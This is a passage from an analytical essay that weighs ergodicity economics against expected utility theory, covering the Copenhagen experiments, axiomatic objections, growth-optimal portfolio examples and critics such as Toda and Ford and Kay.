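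However, a participant can pass the accuracy test by knowing only the order of the images from worst to best, as Skjold and colleagues acknowledge, and knowing the order is almost enough to produce the main result. Suppose that a subject scores the nine images from 1 to 9 and picks the gamble with the higher total. On the multiplicative day the wide gamble scores 9 + 1 = 10 and the narrow one 7 + 4 = 11, so the subject picks the narrow one. On the additive day the wide gamble scores 9 + 2 = 11 and the narrow one 6 + 4 = 10, so the subject picks the wide one. Both choices are growth-optimal, because Meder and colleagues spaced the images evenly in kroner on the additive day and evenly in logarithms on the multiplicative day, so comparing total ranks gives the same answer as comparing total kroner or logarithms.

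The images in the 2026 experiment are slightly less evenly spaced, but the correlation between an image's rank and its effect is still above 0.99 in both sessions, with effects measured in points for the additive session and in logarithms for the multiplicative one. Neither team tested this rule. The participants in Brussels could read the numbers and had no ranks to learn, but that experiment did not measure η.

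Doctor and colleagues' last objection concerns probability weighting, a part of prospect theory that Meder and colleagues left out because every outcome had a 50% chance. In prospect theory, a person may give the better outcome of a fair coin toss a weight below one half. With linear utility and a weight of 0.45, a gamble on 90 or 10 is worth 46 and a gamble on 60 or 40 is worth 49, although both average 50. The weights do not cancel, so Doctor and colleagues are right that leaving them out can distort the estimates. But probability weighting of this kind is unlikely to explain the shift in η, because it would make η fall on the multiplicative day, and in the experiments η rose. An isoelastic utility function matches this person's value for the wide additive gamble when η is about 0.54, and for the wide multiplicative gamble when η is 0.27, because the same weight matters less, relative to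 curvature, when the stakes are larger.

### Direction and size

Skjold and colleagues separate a weak prediction, that η is higher under multiplicative dynamics, from a strong one, that it rises from exactly 0 under additive dynamics to exactly 1 under multiplicative dynamics. The evidence for the weak prediction is very good. In all three Copenhagen datasets, people did not apply a single isoelastic utility function to every round. But ambiguity aversion, a payout ceiling and adding up ranks also predict a rise in η, so a rise alone is weak evidence that people are maximising growth. Doctor and colleagues add that economists have long known of violations of expected utility theory, and that many already prefer generalisations such as prospect theory.

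The size of the shift is more informative. Growth optimality predicted the value of η under both wealth processes before anyone collected the data, whereas neither ambiguity aversion nor a payout ceiling gives a reason for η to rise by 1. Two experiments with different payment rules produced estimates close to the predicted values. However, Skjold and colleagues' very large Bayes factors compare the strong prediction only with no change in η, not with a rise of some other size. Their interval for the multiplicative session also includes values such as 0.7 and 1.4. The rank rule also predicts the same values as growth optimality.

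New experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If an experimenter announced different payout ceilings for the same multiplicative images, someone with a fixed utility function for the final payout would change their choices, while someone following the growth rule that both teams modelled would not. Using unevenly spaced images would identify people who add up ranks.

A third option is a wealth process between the additive and the multiplicative. For example, growth optimality predicts an η of ½ under the process that matches Cramer's square-root utility, a specific value that doesn't follow from a general tendency to be more careful with compounding. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) sets out a design with a parameter that runs from additive to multiplicative dynamics, and examines whether an observer could identify a growth maximiser within a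 reasonable time. Skjold and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people adapt to any process other than the two they tested.

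## Whether this is a new theory of choice or a reinterpretation

Even if people do adjust their choices to the wealth process, that may support a new theory of choice or only a new interpretation of expected utility theory. Peters and Adamou call their account an interpretation in the paper's title. In the 2026 text, however, they also say that expected utility theory "fails on its own terms", because "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Most of the critics' objections are to this larger claim.

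### An average that nobody has to experience

Peters and Adamou object that an expectation value averages over possible futures, only one of which will happen, so it may not resemble anything a person experiences. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory never required anyone to experience the expectation value.

The modern theory starts from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a person can rank all gambles consistently, and that no outcome is so bad that the person would refuse every gamble with even a tiny chance of it. They also assumed independence, meaning that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both cases. From axioms like these they proved that some utility function exists whose expectation value ranks gambles as the person does.

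In the axiomatic version of expected utility theory, utilities come from a person's choices. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, and the person finds $60 for certain exactly as attractive as an 80% chance of $100, then $60 has a utility of 0.8. The average of these utilities represents the person's preferences, and it applies just as well to a bet taken once. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences too. Doctor and colleagues conclude that only Peters's theory needs ergodicity, which it uses to get from long-run growth to an expectation value. They are right, and the charge that mainstream theory tacitly assumes ergodicity fails against the axiomatic version.

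Peters and Gell-Mann also objected that utility functions built from preferences are circular, because an economist encodes a person's choices in a function and then gets the same choices back. This is too harsh, because the axioms rule out some combinations of choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function permits both preferences, because removing an 89% chance of $1 million from each option in the first choice gives the second choice. The economist Maurice Allais used choices like these to argue against the theory in the 1950s. But Peters and Gell-Mann have a point about the function's shape, which the axioms don't explain.

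Peters and Adamou replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with three conditions: the long-run growth rate of v exists, it equals the expected rate, and v is the person's utility function. The first two describe wealth processes, and the third assumes a utility function, whose existence the axioms are used to prove.

They also cover only options that share a transformation. Suppose someone with $10,000 can either add $1,000 a year to it or have it grow by 5% a year. The growth-optimal choice is the 5%, which gives more wealth from year 27 onwards. Over a single year, though, the $1,000 has higher utility under every increasing utility function, so no choice of u makes the two theories agree.

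### An older rule with a new justification

Economists were arguing about growth optimality long before Peters. Henry Latané proposed it for investors in 1959, and in 1976 Harry Markowitz suggested that analysts should not show clients portfolios riskier than the growth-maximising one. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as this traditional approach "with a new metaphysical justification". That description is fair for compounding wealth. The extension to other wealth processes is newer, although Lawson notes that Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini also found growth-optimal uses for square-root and power utility in 2020. Lawson credits Peters's group with noticing that these functions are all ergodicity transformations.

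Ford and Kay also argue that growth optimality is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology. Eleven supporters of the programme, including Peters and Adamou, answered in the same issue of the journal. In their *Reply* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023), they say that Ford and Kay wrongly believe the theory operates only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They say that the uncertainty there is large by any reasonable measure, and they point to experiments in which the two theories predict different choices.

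In the repeated coin toss, uncertainty about a player's average growth rate shrinks over time, but uncertainty about their wealth grows. The standard deviation of average log growth per round falls from 0.046 after 100 rounds to 0.0046 after 10,000, while that of log wealth rises from 4.6 to 46. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right about wealth. But the growth criterion ranks options by growth rate, and the 2026 text itself describes growth optimality as a preference for more wealth "in situations where the passage of time reduces uncertainty".

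Some uncertainty never averages out. Suppose a business will either grow by 10% a year for ever or shrink by 5% a year for ever, with equal probability, and the alternative is a savings account paying 2%. However long the owner waits, the business has a 50% chance of being ahead of the savings account, so neither option meets the growth criterion. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring one long-run rate for every path. Someone who could start a new business every few years would get closer to an average, but people choose a career or a country to live in only a few times. These decisions depend on how a person weighs the good outcome against the bad one, which is what Ford and Kay mean by psychology. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay say that Hulme and colleagues misread them and did not answer their criticism.

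Lawson used axioms to find where the theories differ. Four of them are close to those of expected utility theory: consistent ranking, continuity, independence and a preference for more money. These four allow a person to have any increasing utility function. The fifth, which Lawson calls the ergodicity axiom, requires a person to prefer whichever process has the faster long-run growth in transformed wealth, so the person's tastes play no part in determining the function.

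Lawson only sketches the proof that these axioms work together, and under multiplicative dynamics they do not. Suppose three accounts grow by 3%, 2% and 1% a year. Lawson's continuity axiom requires that some mixture of the 3% and 1% accounts, with some money in the 3% account, rank below the 2% account. But if a saver puts a thousandth of their money in the 3% account and the rest in the 1% account, the mixture overtakes the 2% account after about 700 years and grows at 3% in the long run. With a smaller share in the 3% account, the mixture still overtakes, but later. A lottery between the accounts does not solve the problem, because its long-run growth rate is random, as it was for the business, so there is no single number to compare under the ergodicity axiom. This supports Ford and Kay's claim of incompatibility, at least for wealth that compounds.

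### Ahead in the end, but when?

Paul Samuelson disagreed with earlier growth optimisers about the same question of horizon. He accepted that the growth-optimal investor will almost surely be ahead eventually, but denied that this determines what anyone should prefer at a fixed date. Samuelson and Robert Merton wrote in 1974 that writers had been tempted to replace every investor's utility function with the logarithm because of the law of large numbers.

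A model from Toda (2024), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes the disagreement concrete. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset that returns r and shares with expected return μ and volatility σ, keeping a fraction θ in shares. Log wealth then grows at a long-run rate of

g = r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²,

which is highest at θ = (μ − r)/σ². An investor with isoelastic utility maximises almost the same expression, except that η multiplies the last term:

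V = r + (μ − r)θ − ½ησ²θ².

The best fraction is now (μ − r)/(ησ²), a formula that Merton published in 1969. With η = 1 the two investors are identical.

Suppose the safe return is 2%, the expected return on shares is 8% and their volatility is 20%. The growth-optimal investor borrows to hold 150% of wealth in shares, and that wealth grows at 6.5% a year. An investor with η = 3 holds 50% in shares, and their wealth grows at 4.5%. If each starts with $100,000, their prospects after 30 years are as follows.

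| | 150% in shares | 50% in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | $703,000 | $386,000 |
| One in twenty ends below | $47,000 | $157,000 |
| Chance of ending below $100,000 | 12% | 0.7% |

The growth-optimal investor has a 71% chance of being the richer of the two by then, and it takes about 270 years for that chance to reach 95%. None of these figures depends on a utility function, so someone who rejects expected utility theory still has to choose between the columns. Lawson concedes that "life is pre-asymptotic" and suggests breaking ties in favour of the process that converges sooner, but that doesn't apply here because the growth rates differ.

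Merton's formula does not include the horizon, so an investor with η = 3 holds 50% in shares whether they have one year or a thousand. For this investor, that portfolio is as good as a guaranteed return of 3.5% a year, while the growth-optimal one is only as good as a guaranteed loss of 2.5% a year.

The same investor is a counterexample to the strongest statement in the 2026 text, that an expected utility maximiser is "guaranteed (with probability one) to lose actual utility over time" unless u matches v. With η = 3, utility is (1 − 1/x²)/2, which rises towards its ceiling of ½ as wealth grows at 4.5% a year. This investor falls behind the growth-optimal one but does not lose utility.

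The statement is true of bold investors. In this market, anyone with η below about 0.45 borrows so much that their wealth shrinks in the long run. At η = 0.4 the investor holds 375% of wealth in shares and loses 3.6% a year, while expected wealth grows at 24.5%. Peters and Adamou illustrate their claim with someone who has linear utility and keeps accepting the coin toss. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, agrees that this gambler almost always loses, but replies that economists use utility functions because people care about risk as well as average gain. The claim is more careful in the abstract of the 2026 text, which correctly says that maximising expected outcomes "can" reduce long-run wealth or utility.

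Peters could still object that rare events drive the cautious investor's averages, just as rare winners drive the average in the coin toss. For the 150% portfolio after 30 years, half the expected value of 1/x², the term that lowers utility, comes from outcomes below about $3,200, which have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring. But a person may reasonably ignore a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fortune and still pay to avoid the same chance of ruin. How much to pay depends on the person's preferences, which the passage of time does not determine.

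### A gamble that also defeats the logarithm

Doctor and colleagues constructed an example in which the growth criterion gives an absurd answer. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). B therefore gives a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million and a 0.03% chance of ending with practically nothing. Nearly everyone would pick B, but under the growth criterion A is the better choice.

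In powers of ten, A has a growth rate of −3 a round. For B the rate is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) = −19.0001,

so the growth criterion selects A. But this sum is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, so Bernoulli's utility function selects A as well. So does every isoelastic function with η above 1, including the one that belongs to the cautious investor with 50% in shares. The example counts against growth optimality and against logarithmic utility for the same reason. Both treat the difference between a thousandth of a cent and 10^(−199,996) dollars as enormous, when neither sum buys anything.

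Expected utility theory can easily explain a choice of B, because it permits other utility functions. If u is the logarithm of wealth plus $1,000, perhaps to reflect help from relatives, the person prefers B by a wide margin. Peters and Adamou cannot adjust v to fit a person's preferences in this way. They could reasonably reply that someone who can rely on relatives doesn't face purely multiplicative dynamics. They could also point out that three rounds are not the long run. But if the game continued, A would not have an even chance of being ahead until about round 6,900, and by then anyone who chose it would have had nothing to spend for thousands of rounds.

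### Testability and consumption

Toda's title is harsher than the paper's argument. Toda calls the programme pseudoscience because it has produced no falsifiable implications, yet accepts that the portfolio formula is falsifiable. An economist could measure μ, r and σ and check whether investors hold a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in shares. The growth rule is easier to refute here than expected utility theory, which can be made to fit any positive holding with some value of η and makes a testable prediction only when returns or volatility change. The Copenhagen experiments tested a further prediction, that η moves from 0 to 1. Toda mentions the first of them only to say that Doctor and colleagues criticised it.

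A better reason to worry about testability is Peters and Adamou's own statement that an observed utility function "encodes a perceived wealth process". If so, the investor who holds 50% in shares might be a growth maximiser who believes that volatility is 35%, or that shares beat the safe asset by only 2 percentage points. Either belief gives the same portfolio as η = 3. A researcher who infers the perceived process from the choices can never refute the theory. Testing it requires controlling the wealth process, as the experimenters did, or measuring people's beliefs separately.

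Toda's other challenge is harder to meet. A person lives for three periods, youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income in each, and decides how much to consume and how to invest the rest. Wealth follows

W(t+1) = (R_f + (R(t+1) − R_f)θ(t)) × (W(t) − C(t)) + Y(t+1),

where C is consumption, Y is income, and R and R_f are the gross returns on shares and on the safe asset. Toda says that any first-year doctoral student in economics could set this problem up, and asks what ergodicity economics has to say about it.

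Taken literally, the growth rule implies that a person should consume nothing, because every dollar spent reduces later wealth. Expected utility theory can determine how much to spend once someone specifies the utility of consumption. With logarithmic utility, no impatience and no income after the first period, a person with $90,000 spends $30,000 in youth, half of what remains in middle age and the rest in retirement. They invest whatever they have not yet spent in the growth-optimal portfolio. The growth rule can therefore determine how this person invests, but not how much they spend. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about parents, who want to spend more while their children are young.

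Toda also writes as though Peters and Gell-Mann's promised sequel had not appeared. Peters and Adamou's paper is that sequel, but it does not deal with consumption. In the 2026 text they cite separate work on discounting, the preference for getting money sooner, but the person in their model still only accumulates wealth.

### What the critics dispute

Peters and Adamou make three claims that people on both sides tend to treat as one. The first is that maximising expected utility is mathematically equivalent to maximising long-run growth when u matches v. The critics hardly dispute this. Doctor and colleagues say that economists have often noted similar correspondences between choices over time, under risk and affecting several people. Ford and Kay's claim of incompatibility concerns growth optimality as a general theory and doesn't rule out the special cases. Mathematically, then, the paper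 is a reinterpretation, with an extension to wealth processes that few people had considered.

Peters and Adamou also claim that the wealth process explains where utility functions come from. Critics object mainly that this leaves out psychology. Doctor and colleagues cite a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries as one of thousands that found individuals differ in their attitudes to risk. Such differences do not rule out an influence from wealth dynamics, and economists have also looked for the origins of utility in growth. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson (2022) prove that maximising utility is equivalent to maximising growth when each individual's luck is separate. When everyone shares the same luck, maximising growth is instead equivalent to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio. Peters and Adamou's explanation of utility functions is the most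 original part of their case, because it predicts that the same person's apparent utility function will change with the circumstances.

The last claim is a rule to choose the option with the fastest long-run growth. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Peters and Adamou write that the programme "postulates" this behaviour. Samuelson, Doctor and colleagues, and Ford and Kay reject the rule as a general guide, and the portfolio example gives them good reason to. But someone can reject the rule and still accept the explanation. People may have learned caution from living with compounding gains and losses, and may still be right to hold less in shares than the growth rule recommends.
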